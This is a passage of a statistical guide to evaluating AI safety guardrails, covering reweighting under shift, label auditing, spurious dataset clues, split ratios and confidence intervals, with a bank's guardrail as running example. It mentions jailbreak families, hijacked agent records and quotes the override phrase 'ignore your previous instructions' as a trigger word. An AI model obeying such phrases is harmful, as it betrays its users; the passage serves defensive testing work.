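The bank can correct its false positive rate by giving Polish messages more weight. Under covariate shift the labels stay correct, so a tester can reweight the evaluation set to imitate traffic. Each example's weight is a density ratio, meaning how common such an input is in traffic divided by how common it is in the evaluation set:

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{traffic}}(x)}{p_{\text{eval}}(x)}, \qquad \hat f = \frac{\sum_{\text{harmless, flagged}} w_i}{\sum_{\text{harmless}} w_i}.$$

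Polish messages make up 18% of traffic and 4% of the evaluation set, so each gets a weight of 4.5. Every other message gets 82/96, or 0.854. The guardrail wrongly flagged 10 Polish messages and 40 others, which now count as 45 and 34.2. Dividing their sum by the total weight of 5,000 gives a false positive rate of 1.58%, up from 1%. This is within the range of 1.4% to 1.6% that the bank got from its flag rate.

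Weighting by one property takes a few lines of arithmetic. To account for language, length, topic and their combinations all at once, the tester can use a classifier that separates the two sets, like the one in the classifier two-sample test. If $p(x)$ is its estimated probability that a message came from traffic, and it trained on $n_E$ evaluation messages and $n_T$ traffic messages, then

$$w(x) = \frac{n_E}{n_T}\cdot\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)}.$$

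With 5,000 evaluation messages and 20,000 from traffic, a probability of 0.8 gives a weight of 1, because 80% of the training messages came from traffic. A probability of 0.95 gives a weight of 4.75. Unlike sampling weights, these weights are estimates, and a small error in a probability close to 1 greatly changes the weight.

*Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) reduces one source of error by computing each example's weight with a classifier trained on other examples. The paper tests this on census income data from groups of different ages and checks whether the weighted data match the target. Before weighting, the largest difference between the data and the target in any feature's average was 0.558 standard deviations in one sample and 0.536 in another. Weighting cut these to 0.156 and 0.187, so the match improved but wasn't exact. The bank can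 run the same check by comparing the weighted shares of Polish messages, short messages and so on with their shares in traffic.

Recall is harder to correct this way, because a traffic sample contains too few harmful messages to give useful weights for the harmful half of the evaluation set.

### Effective sample size

Large weights make an estimate less precise. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

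$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which equals the number of examples when all weights are the same, and falls towards 1 as a single example takes over. For the bank's 5,000 harmless messages it is about 3,310, so weighting costs roughly a third of the sample.

Other cases are much worse. Suppose a company launches in Mexico, where 76% of its traffic is in Spanish, but only four of the 100 harmless messages in its evaluation set are in Spanish.

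| Language | Messages | Weight of each | Share of total weight | False positive rate if the guardrail flags just one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish | 4 | 19 | 76% | 19% |
| English | 96 | 0.25 | 24% | 0.25% |

The sum of the weights is 100 and the sum of their squares is 1,450, so the effective sample size is 6.9, and four messages largely determine the result. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), which applies the same weights to panels of simulated customers, notes that an effective sample size of 100 from a panel of 10,000 means the estimate is effectively based on 100 observations.

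One remedy is to flatten the weights by raising them to a power between 0 and 1. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes this as a way to stabilise training, and it can be used in testing too. With a power of one half, the weights in the example become 4.36 and 0.5, and the effective sample size rises to 43. But Spanish messages now have only 27% of the total weight, so the estimate of the false positive rate is steadier but applies to a mix of languages that the company doesn't have. Collecting 200 more Spanish messages would be better.

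Weighting can't help with kinds of messages that are missing from the evaluation set, because there are no examples to give more weight to. More than half of the bank's real messages are follow-ups in a conversation, and its evaluation set contains none.

### When the classifier separates the sets perfectly

Leong's study of deployed safety classifiers, which also tested the KS-test monitor, found a failure that the effective sample size can hide. Leong wanted to adapt four classifiers to new data without new labels. For each message, the method outputs "safe", "unsafe" or, when it can't rule out either, both. It is designed to include the right label 90% of the time. It sets its cutoff on 300 labelled examples, which Leong weighted to resemble the new data. Leong calculated the weights with a logistic regression on embeddings of 768 to 4,096 numbers and limited each weight to between 0.1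 and 10.

For three of the four classifiers (Text-Moderation, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma), the regression separated the old and new data perfectly. It gave every labelled example almost no chance of belonging to the new data, so all 300 weights were set to the lower limit of 0.1. Because the weights were equal, they had no effect on the results, and the effective sample size was about 300 out of 300, which would normally be a good sign.

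The main cause seems to be that the embeddings have too many dimensions for so few examples. In a control for Text-Moderation, Leong randomly divided ordinary messages into two groups, so there was no real difference to find. The regression still separated the groups with 94% accuracy on its training data, but did no better than chance on unseen messages. Even so, 30% of the weights hit the lower limit.

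Compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers made the weights vary again. On a set of public jailbreak prompts, the share of messages whose output included the right label rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 64 numbers, ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again, and with 128, both models' weights did. Leong didn't measure whether compression also helped on paraphrased prompts or on prompts with adversarial suffixes, which are strings of text optimised to fool a classifier.

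The experiment is a harsh test of weighting because all the labelled examples were harmless and all the new ones were harmful. Both the base rate and the inputs changed, and no weighting of harmless examples can make up for the missing harmful ones. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how weighting fails than of how much accuracy compression would restore on real traffic.

A tester can catch this failure by checking how many weights are at a limit and how well the separating classifier does on unseen messages. If the classifier is nearly perfect on unseen messages, the sets barely overlap, and the tester needs new examples. If it is perfect only on its training data, a few simple properties such as language, length and topic will probably give more useful weights than the full embedding.

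### What reweighting cost on CLINC

Even perfect weights don't make a system better at its task. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer only when they are confident enough. It used CLINC150, a public dataset of requests to a virtual assistant. The models assign each request to one of the assistant's functions, but some requests fit none of them. The target was 90% precision, meaning that 90% of the models' answers would be right.

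Such out-of-scope requests made up 6.25% of the evaluation pool. When Priye and colleagues raised their share to 30%, the old confidence thresholds gave a precision of 75.3%. Resetting the thresholds on data reweighted to the new mix had these results:

| Weights | Precision | Requests answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact, from the known change in the mix | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| Estimated with a classifier | 86.7% | 68.7% |

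The models met the target with the exact weights, but answered fewer than half of the requests. With the estimated weights, they answered more but missed the target. An operator would normally have only estimated weights, because calculating the exact ones requires knowing the new share of out-of-scope requests. Guardrails involve a similar trade-off, since an operator who raises the threshold to keep precision up when harmful queries are rarer will miss more of them.

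### Why concept shift needs new labels

Suppose the bank's old policy prohibited explaining how card skimmers work, and version 5 allows it so that customers can protect themselves. Customers send the same messages as before, so the density ratio is 1 for every message and weighting changes nothing. The guardrail's scores and flag rate also stay the same, so monitoring them wouldn't reveal the change either.

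The error rates do change. Suppose 200 of the 5,000 harmful examples in the evaluation set are questions about skimmers, and the guardrail flags 190 of them. Under version 5, all 200 count as harmless. Recall falls only slightly, from 90% to 89.8% (4,310 of 4,800), but the false positive rate rises from 1% to 4.6% (240 of 5,200).

Priye and colleagues simulated such a change by turning some of the models' confident, correct answers into errors while leaving the requests alone. When they changed 5% of those answers, setting the thresholds on newly labelled data brought precision back to 91.3%, but the models answered only 51.7% of requests. When they changed 10%, no threshold passed the test for 90% precision, and the models answered nothing. A monitor that labelled 5% of traffic detected a smaller change, of 2.5%, within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

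A planned policy change is easier to handle, because the bank knows which rule it rewrote. It can search the evaluation set for every example about skimmers and have people relabel those under version 5, along with examples on related topics such as cloned cards. The other labels can stay. If the bank doesn't know what changed, it has to label a fresh random sample of traffic.

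## Checking labels and unintended clues in the dataset

The people or models that label an evaluation set make errors too. If the guardrail flags a message labelled harmless, either the guardrail or the label could be wrong, but it counts as the guardrail's error either way. The tester can't fully avoid this, because someone has to read the policy and decide what counts as harmful. But the tester can find out how often the labels are wrong, and whether that is often enough to matter.

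### Written rules and independent labels

Labellers need a more detailed policy than most companies write. They can't tell from "Don't help with fraud" whether the bank's assistant may explain how thieves copy cards. The bank should give them an example of each kind of borderline message, with the right label and the reason for it, and add examples as labellers find new kinds.

Two people should then label each message without seeing each other's answers, the original label or the guardrail's decision. Suppose A and B label the same 1,000 messages:

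| | B: harmful | B: harmless | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: harmful | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| A: harmless | 20 | 890 | 910 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

They agree on 950 messages, or 95%. But two people who marked 9% and 8% of messages as harmful at random would already agree on 0.09 × 0.08 + 0.91 × 0.92 = 84.4%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

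$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.95 - 0.844}{1 - 0.844} = 0.68.$$

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If both labellers had marked half the messages as harmful, 95% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.90, so kappa is hard to interpret without the base rate. It also helps to look only at the 110 messages that at least one labeller called harmful. Both did so for 60 of them, or 55%, so the harmful labels are much less reliable than one would expect from 95% agreement.

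In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) had three people label models' answers to nine kinds of attack, and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers. For a family of role-play jailbreaks called DAN, the labellers were unanimous on 92% of answers, but kappa was only 0.527. For GCG, which adds computer-generated strings to a request, they were unanimous on only 80%, but kappa was 0.725. The two DAN figures imply that about 94% of all DAN labels were in the same category, so chance alone would have produced most of the agreement.

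Neither figure detects mistakes that labellers share. If both labellers misread an ambiguous policy in the same way, kappa is 1. The bank can check for this by mixing in some messages that the policy's author has already labelled.

### Disputes and unclear cases

Someone who knows the policy well should settle disagreements. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), which covers requests that include images, describes an unusually careful procedure. Two of five annotators and a language model label each item independently. If an item is disputed, a sixth annotator and a second language model each propose an answer. The three annotators who haven't labelled the item then vote between the proposals without knowing where each one came from.

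A method that needs less human labelling is to have models label everything and send people only the examples they disagree on. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026), three language models from different companies relabelled 32,460 examples from nine safety datasets. The researchers accepted a label if all three models agreed on whether the example was safe and, if it was unsafe, on which of 15 categories it violated. That settled 20,133 examples, and people decided the other 12,327 (38%). The labels the models agreed on could still be wrong, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. To check, people could label a random 600 of those examples. If they found no errors, the error rate among the agreed labels would probably be below 0.5%.

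Models may also label the overall verdict more accurately than the details. *ATBench* (2026) describes a human audit of an entire set of AI agents' action records, after rules and language models had filtered it. The reviewers changed the safe/unsafe verdict for only 5 records, but made 165 corrections to finer labels, such as the source of the risk or the type of harm, on 129 unsafe records. A dataset with errors like these might be good enough to measure overall recall but not recall for each category. The reviewers were on the research team and revised labels that the record didn't support, so they may have missed errors that a fresh labeller would have caught.

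The policy doesn't settle whether some messages are harmful, such as "My mum's in hospital and I need to pay her rent from her account." If labellers have to choose between "harmful" and "harmless", a gap in the policy gets counted as a guardrail error. It is better to allow "unclear" as a label and report how much those cases could change the result. Suppose labellers mark 4,960 messages as harmless, of which the guardrail flags 50, and 40 as unclear, of which it flags 12. The false positive rate is 1.01% without the unclear messages and 1.24% if all of them are harmless.

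### How label errors change the measured rates

Suppose a share $e$ of the examples labelled harmless are really harmful. A guardrail with recall $r$ and a true false positive rate $f$ will then appear to have a false positive rate of

$$f_{\text{measured}} = (1-e)f + er.$$

This assumes that recall is the same on mislabelled attacks as on others. It may be lower, since attacks that fooled a labeller are probably subtle. With $e$ at 0.5%, three guardrails would get these results:

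| Guardrail | True false positive rate | Recall | Measured false positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | 0% | 100% | 0.50% |
| Good | 0.05% | 90% | 0.50% |
| Weak | 0.05% | 40% | 0.25% |

If the target false positive rate is 0.05%, the perfect guardrail's measured rate is ten times too high. The weak guardrail looks twice as good as the perfect one because it fails to flag most of the mislabelled attacks. A labelling error rate of 0.5% would be excellent for most projects, but it is too high for measuring a false positive rate of 0.05%.

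Recall is less sensitive to wrong labels in a balanced test. If 2% of the examples labelled harmful are really harmless, a recall of 90% is measured as about 88%. But real attacks are so rare in a random sample of traffic that mislabelled harmless messages can outnumber them, even when labellers make few mistakes. Suppose 200 of 100,000 messages are harmful, and the labellers also mark 0.2% of the harmless ones as harmful. That adds about 200 mislabelled messages to the 200 real attacks. A guardrail that catches 180 of the real attacks and flags 1% of harmless messages would then appear to have a recall of about 46% instead of 90%. A second person should therefore check every message labelled harmful.

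### Reviewing only the guardrail's apparent errors

Checking only the examples where the guardrail and the label disagree biases the score in the guardrail's favour, although it saves time. Reviewers correct the wrong labels that counted against the guardrail, but they never see the examples where both are wrong in the same way, so those errors are still scored as correct.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and the guardrail is right on 85% of examples whether or not the label is:

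| | Label right | Label wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guardrail right | 765 | 85 |
| Guardrail wrong | 135 | 15 |

The guardrail matches the label on 765 + 15 = 780 examples, so its accuracy appears to be 78%. A reviewer checks the other 220 and corrects 85 labels. The guardrail's measured accuracy is now 86.5%, higher than the true 85%. A second guardrail that is also right 85% of the time, but makes unrelated mistakes, would score about 84% on the corrected labels, because the 15 labels that are still wrong all match the first guardrail's wrong answers.

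Suleymanov and colleagues audited labels in this way. Their guardrail, CourtGuard, uses language models to debate whether an answer breaks a written policy, and another model to decide. They reviewed examples that CourtGuard had flagged despite a "safe" label, and changed a label only if three people all agreed with CourtGuard's reasoning. They changed 14.67% of the labels in their sample of BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers, and 14.44% in their sample of ToxicChat. These changes raised the measured accuracy of one version of CourtGuard from 75% to 89% on BeaverTails, and that of another guardrail, WildGuard, from 80% to 89%. On ToxicChat, CourtGuard's accuracy rose from 72% to 86% and WildGuard's from 66% to 77%.

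WildGuard's improvement suggests that many of the new labels are better than the old ones. But CourtGuard gained more on both datasets, as one would expect when the cases reviewed were those where it disagreed with the old labels. The auditors also judged CourtGuard's reasoning instead of labelling from scratch. Some changes reflect a different policy rather than a mistake. For example, an answer in JailJudge, another dataset in the audit, recommended cinnamon and raw eggs for diabetes and was originally labelled safe. The auditors relabelled it unsafe because their policy prohibits presenting false information as fact.

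The bank can avoid this bias by reviewing everything the guardrail flags, whatever its label, and a sample of what it passes, as it would in a shadow deployment. The reviewers shouldn't see the guardrail's decisions.

### Cleaning JailbreakHub and WildChat

Public datasets can need far more work than this. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, built a dated collection of jailbreaks and harmless prompts to study how guardrails age. Some of the jailbreaks came from JailbreakHub, a collection from online forums and prompt-sharing sites. After removing duplicates from 3,219 prompts labelled as jailbreaks, the researchers had 2,674, which they sorted as follows:

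| Group | Prompts | Kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Role-play prompts found with keywords | 1,036 | 0 |
| Likely jailbreaks found with typical phrases, then checked by hand | 318 | 223 |
| The rest, all labelled by hand | 1,320 | 715 |
| Total | 2,674 | 938 |

The paper's text gives the final number of jailbreaks as 900, but its counts add up to 938: 866 without a harmful request attached and 72 with one. Either way, about a third of the prompts were kept. Many of the removed prompts weren't harmless. Piet and colleagues wanted only "universal" jailbreaks, which work with any harmful request, so they removed long stories written to obtain one piece of explicit content. Those stories would still be valid test examples for a guardrail whose policy forbids such content. Other removed entries were instructions to the reader on how to use a prompt, or borderline or harmless prompts.

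Piet and colleagues took their harmless examples from WildChat, which also contains jailbreak attempts. To find these, they had a language model answer every prompt and ran OpenAI's moderation service on the answers. They then read the 1,200 prompts that had produced toxic answers and found 54 jailbreaks, 0.27% of the original set. Removing them left 19,650 harmless prompts. A perfect guardrail would flag all 54, so if they had stayed labelled harmless, its false positive rate would have appeared to be 0.27%, nearly three times the 0.1% rate at which the researchers report recall. Some jailbreaks probably remain, because the search would have missed any that failed to get a toxic answer from this particular model.

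### Features that give away the label

Even a dataset with perfect labels can have unintended clues, which are features that predict the label in the dataset but wouldn't in real traffic. Suppose the bank's harmful examples are long jailbreak templates and its harmless ones are short customer questions. A guardrail could score well by flagging anything over 200 words, but it would then block a customer who pastes in a long letter. Testing on a randomly held-out fifth of the data wouldn't reveal this, because the same clue is in both the training and test data. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) makes this point about fake-news and sarcasm detection.

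The test is to train a model on the suspected clue alone. For length, this could be a logistic regression whose only input is the word count. If the model predicts the labels of unseen examples much better than always choosing the more common label would, the dataset has a problem. The same test works for an example's source, language, opening words or punctuation.

Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, found that image size predicted the label in the chat section of MSSBench, a benchmark that asks models whether a request is safe given a photograph. For example, a question about photographing trains is safe from above a rail yard but not from the track. The unsafe photographs tended to have larger files and larger dimensions, and a rule that called a photograph unsafe if its longest side was over 640 pixels was right 82.3% of the time. Of seven commercial models,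 four did worse than the rule, two did about as well, and only Claude Opus 5.5 did better, at 88.4%. On a corrected set of 88 pairs, the rule did no better than chance, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 92.0%, so its result evidently didn't depend on image size. The other five benchmarks in the audit had no comparable problem, and simple size rules reached at most 58.2% on them.

A clue may exist in only part of a dataset. *AgentDrift* (2026) presents records of AI agents, some of which an attacker has hijacked through hidden instructions. The paper tests a rule that ignores what the agent did and predicts the most common training label for the simulated environment, such as a particular set of bank accounts. The rule was right for 86.1% of test records, compared with 55.8% for always choosing the more common label. It reached 98.2% on medical tasks but only 47.7% on email tasks, so the email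 results are more trustworthy than the others in this respect.

Some clues are real evidence of an attack. In the same dataset, 71.0% of hijacked records contain at least one of 26 suspicious keywords, compared with 23.9% of normal ones. Attackers use such words, so a guardrail should be able to consider them. But 20.4% of hijacked records contain none of these keywords and no outside recipient or web address. A tester can report recall on those records separately to show what the guardrail catches without these easy signs.

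If a clue is spurious, the tester can delete the examples that depend on it most. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) describes how Namjoo and colleagues did this for TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. Before pruning, a model given only six features of an answer, such as its length and use of negation, could tell right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.715. Pruning reduced the AUC to 0.528 without changing the ranking of the models tested on the benchmark. Pruning can also remove ordinary examples, so the bank would have to compare the remaining examples with its traffic again.

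### A dataset balanced by position

Position is a common clue in data on prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in text the model processes, such as an email or web page. If every attack in the dataset is inside a document and every legitimate instruction is outside it, a guardrail can learn to flag any instruction in a document. Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, built a synthetic dataset to prevent this. Most of its prompts consist of a task, such as summarising or translating, followed by a document in quotation marks. An extra instruction appears either inside the quotation or after it, and can be malicious or harmless in both places:

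| Position of the instruction | Malicious | Harmless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inside the quoted document | 1,010 | 858 |
| After the quoted document | 707 | 858 |

A harmless instruction inside the quoted document could be a request for a colleague to correct a due date, and a harmless one after it could be a request for the model to keep its reply brief. A rule that labels instructions inside the document malicious and those after it harmless is right for 1,868 (1,010 + 858) of the 3,433 prompts, or 54.4%. This is close to the 50% expected by chance, so position alone is of little use for telling the two apart.

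Other clues can remain after one is removed. The dataset includes attacks in encoded text, such as base64, and attacks split into pieces that the model has to reassemble, but no harmless prompts in those forms. When Akhi added just 24 such attacks to the training data, detection of encoded attacks in a new test set rose from 23.3% to 96.0%. But the share of harmless encoded prompts that the guardrail correctly passed fell from 92.0% to 9.3%. The guardrail had apparently learned to treat encoded text as an attack. A test set without harmless encoded prompts would have shown only the improvement.

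### Harmless prompts with attack words

Single words can be clues too. "Ignore" is common in prompt injections ("ignore your previous instructions"), but also in programmers' questions about ignoring whitespace. *InjecGuard* (2024) introduced NotInject, a test set for this problem. To build it, the developers ranked words by frequency in a set of attacks and in a set of ordinary prompts, then picked those that ranked much higher among the attacks. They removed words unrelated to attacks, which left 113 trigger words, and had language models write harmless prompts containing them. The test has three parts, with one, two and three trigger words per prompt respectively. The developers' own guardrail, later renamed PIGuard, was also trained on harmless prompts containing trigger words.

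A high false positive rate on such prompts doesn't prove that the words cause it, since the prompts may be unusual in other ways. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) checked this by removing the trigger words and testing again. The table gives the share of harmless prompts that five guardrails flagged.

| Guardrail | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with three trigger words | Same prompts, trigger words removed |
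| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

For ProtectAI v2, the trigger words account for most of the rise. For Lakera Guard, the rate was 49 points higher on the trigger-word prompts than on ordinary ones, but removing the words lowered it by only 11 points. Most of the difference must come from something else about these prompts, such as their topics or style. The paper attributes rises of up to 50% to a single trigger word, but these results don't support that claim. Deleting words can also leave odd sentences, so replacing each trigger word with a neutral word of the same kind is a cleaner test.

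Some guardrails do much better. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), IBM's Granite guardrail flagged 1.77% of NotInject prompts with one trigger word and 10.62% of those with three, while two other guardrails flagged none. These rates mean little without recall, the share of attacks a guardrail catches. *CourtGuard* (Wu and Maslowski, 2025), which is unrelated to the other system of that name, tested small language models as prompt injection detectors. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini correctly passed 99% of NotInject prompts but caught only 17% of attacks hidden in emails. Google's Gemma 3 passed 58% and caught 96%.

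The bank could build a similar test from its own data. Words such as "PIN", "clone" and "bypass" are probably more common in its harmful examples than in its harmless ones. The bank can collect real customers' questions that contain these words, and write a few hundred more if the log has too few.

### Checks to pass before computing a score

1. Record which version of the policy the labels follow, and relabel any example that an older version would treat differently.
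2. Remove duplicates, prompts with no actual request in them, and anything in a form the guardrail would never receive.
3. Have two people label each example without seeing each other's labels, the original label or any guardrail's decision. If that costs too much, do it for a random sample and for every example that one person labels harmful.
4. Calculate raw agreement, kappa, and the agreement on examples that at least one person called harmful. If agreement is poor, rewrite the policy and label again.
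5. Give disputes to someone who knows the policy well, and mark an example "unclear" if the policy doesn't settle it.
6. Estimate the label error rate among supposedly harmless examples by rechecking a random sample. It should be well below the target false positive rate. For a target of 0.05%, even 6,000 rechecked examples with no errors would show only that the label error rate is probably no higher than the target. If that is too many, plan to review everything the guardrail flags.
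7. Train limited models on length, source, language, format and position, one at a time and then together, and compare each with always choosing the commoner label. Do this for each large slice of the data as well as the whole set.
8. Make sure that every common format and position has both harmful and harmless examples.
9. Add harmless examples with attack words, along with copies in which neutral words replace them.
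10. Freeze the labels. If someone finds a mistake later, correct it for every guardrail and recalculate all the scores.

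## The 80/20 split and how many test examples are enough

Once the labels are frozen, a developer who trains a guardrail splits the examples into a training set and a test set. Usually 80% go to training and 20% to testing.

### The procedure

Suppose the bank has 5,000 labelled messages, of which 50 are harmful.

1. Remove duplicates, so that no message can land on both sides of the split, and stop editing the file.
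2. Shuffle the harmful and the harmless messages separately. Record the random seed so that someone else can reproduce the split.
3. Put 20% of each group in the test set.
4. Put 20% of what remains of each group in the validation set, and the rest in the training set.
5. Train several candidate guardrails on the training set. Use the validation set to choose one of them and its threshold.
6. Run that guardrail on the test set once, and report the counts.

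| Set | Share of the data | Messages | Harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 64% | 3,200 | 32 |
| Validation | 16% | 800 | 8 |
| Test | 20% | 1,000 | 10 |

Stratification means splitting each class separately. If the bank shuffled everything together instead, the test set would contain 10 harmful messages on average, but could easily have 5 or 15.

Developers are most tempted to repeat the last step. Insper's *Train/Val/Test Split*, a university course page, gives a "golden rule" that anyone who changes the model after seeing the test score has begun tuning on the test set. Suppose the bank's guardrail misses two attacks in Polish, and the team adds Polish attacks to the training data. That is a sensible fix, but the bank needs new test messages to measure how well it worked.

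Developers also often retrain on all the data after the test, and Dobbin and Simon (2011) start from this practice in *Optimally splitting cases for training and testing high dimensional classifiers*. The extra data will probably help a guardrail a little, but retraining can shift its scores. The old threshold may then give a different false positive rate, and the bank has no unused messages left to check it with.

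### Where the ratio comes from

*Sample Observed Effects* (2021) gives two common explanations for the 80/20 split. One is the Pareto principle, the observation that 80% of effects often come from 20% of causes, and the other is a scaling law that Isabelle Guyon published in 1997. The Pareto principle is unrelated to how many test examples are needed, and Joseph (2022), in *Optimal Ratio for Data Splitting*, calls it just a rule of thumb.

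Guyon's law applies to the validation set, not the test set. *Asymptotic Statistical Theory of Overtraining and Cross-Validation* (Amari, Murata and colleagues, 1997) reports Guyon's finding that the best share of data to hold out for validation is inversely proportional to the square root of the model's complexity, so a model four times as complex should have half the validation share. The paper also derives a similar rule for validation data used to decide when to stop training a neural network. With $m$ adjustable parameters, the best validation share is about $1/\sqrt{2m}$, which is 7% for 100 parameters.

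Some developers cite Michael Kearns instead. *PhotoRaptor* (2016), a paper on software for astronomers, cites him alongside the 80/20 rule. But the conference version of Kearns's paper, *A Bound on the Error of Cross Validation*, recommends holding out about 10%. He generated 5,000 examples from simple step functions, flipped 30% of the labels, and used the held-out part to choose how many steps the model should have. When the true function had 10 steps, holding out anywhere from 10% to 50% worked about equally well. With 100 steps, 50% was clearly too much. He too was choosing a model, so his 10% is advice about the size of a validation set.

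Joseph did study the test set. He assumed that a linear regression with $p$ parameters describes the data well, and looked for the test share $\gamma$ that keeps the measured error both small and stable. A small training set makes the model worse, and a small test set makes the measurement noisier. For large datasets, this comes down to minimising

$$\frac{2p}{1-\gamma} + \frac{2}{\gamma}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \gamma^* = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p}+1}.$$

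The test share is 50% for one parameter, 20% for 16 and 10% for 81. So 80/20 is the best split for a regression with 16 parameters, and applying it twice gives the 64/16/20 split in the table above. On a dataset on concrete strength, Joseph estimated that $p$ was at least 41 and chose 90/10. A 50/50 split of the same data reversed the ranking of two of the four models he compared.

Nobody knows what $p$ should be for a guardrail with millions of parameters. Joseph suggests that the effective number may be small, because training methods restrict what the parameters can do, but his theory doesn't cover that case. His formula also doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. A company with 1,000 examples and one with a million would both hold out 20%, which is 200 examples for the first and 200,000 for the second.

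Other criteria give different splits. Dobbin and Simon looked for the split that most accurately estimates how well a classifier trained on all the data would perform. The error in that estimate comes from chance in which examples go into training, chance in which go into the test, and the bias from training on fewer examples than the final classifier will have. In five real gene-expression datasets, the best training share ranged from 26% to 63%. Using two thirds every time would have added at most 2.2 percentage points to the typical error of the accuracy estimate, and 0.4 points or less in four of the five. *Test Set Sizing Via Random Matrix Theory* (2021) derives a much smaller training share for linear regression on a very large dataset, with the number of training examples growing only as the two-thirds power of the total, or roughly 10,000 out of a million.

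There is similar disagreement about how much data to set aside for calibrating a model's margins of error, which is similar to setting a threshold. *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction* (2026) concludes that the best share depends on the learning algorithm. *PRAISE* (2026), a guide for scientists who don't program, still lists 80:20 and 64:16:20 as the conventional splits but notes that there is no consensus on them.

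### What ten harmful messages can show

The precision of a test depends on how many examples of each class it contains. The bank's test set has 1,000 messages, but its recall estimate uses only the 10 harmful ones. If the guardrail catches 9, recall is 90%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 60% to 98%. This interval contains every value of the true recall for which the result would lie within 1.96 standard errors. For an observed share $\hat p$ of $n$ examples and $z = 1.96$, it is

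$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

Most textbooks use a simpler formula, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, but for 9 out of 10 it gives 71% to 109%. If the guardrail catches all 10, the formula gives 100% to 100%, as if nothing were uncertain, while the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests of language models. With 100 questions, the textbook formula's 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time, and the shortfall was larger in smaller tests. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, also recommended the Wilson interval for small samples.

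A dataset needs to be very large for an 80/20 split to leave enough harmful examples in the test set to measure recall well. The last column assumes 1% of the data is harmful.

| Harmful examples in the test set | Caught | 95% Wilson interval | Dataset needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9 | 60% to 98% | 5,000 |
| 50 | 45 | 79% to 96% | 25,000 |
| 100 | 90 | 83% to 94% | 50,000 |
| 500 | 450 | 87% to 92% | 250,000 |
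| 1,000 | 900 | 88% to 92% | 500,000 |

Changing the ratio would help the bank very little. Even a 50/50 split of its 5,000 messages would put only 25 harmful ones in the test set, and the interval would still be more than 20 points wide. The guardrail would also have fewer harmful messages to learn from.

The validation set has the same problem. It contains 792 harmless messages, so a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of them depends on less than one message.

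All these intervals assume independent examples. If the 100 harmful examples in the third row were 10 rewrites of each of 10 attacks, with a correlation of 0.5 between rewrites of the same attack, they would carry about as much information as 18 independent examples. The interval would then be roughly 69% to 97%.

### Supporting a false positive rate below 0.05%

A good guardrail may raise no false alarms at all in a test, which doesn't mean its false positive rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of no false alarms among $n$ independent harmless messages is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

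$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember when a report on an operation lists no complications. They stated it for samples of more than 30. The bank's test set has 990 harmless messages, so a perfect result would only show that the false positive rate is probably below 0.3%. To show that the rate is probably below 0.05%, the bank would have to test 6,000 harmless messages without a false alarm. If the test set is a fifth of the data, the bank needs 30,000 harmless messages altogether.

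One false alarm raises the requirement to about 9,500 messages, and two raise it to about 12,600. (The bank should fix the number before the test, since a tester who keeps adding messages until the result looks good will pass too many guardrails.)

A good guardrail can easily fail this test. If its actual false positive rate is 0.02%, well under the target, it still has a 70% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 6,000 messages. If the test instead used about 24,000 messages and allowed up to six false alarms, this guardrail would pass about 80% of the time, and the test would be just as strict for a guardrail whose rate is 0.05%.

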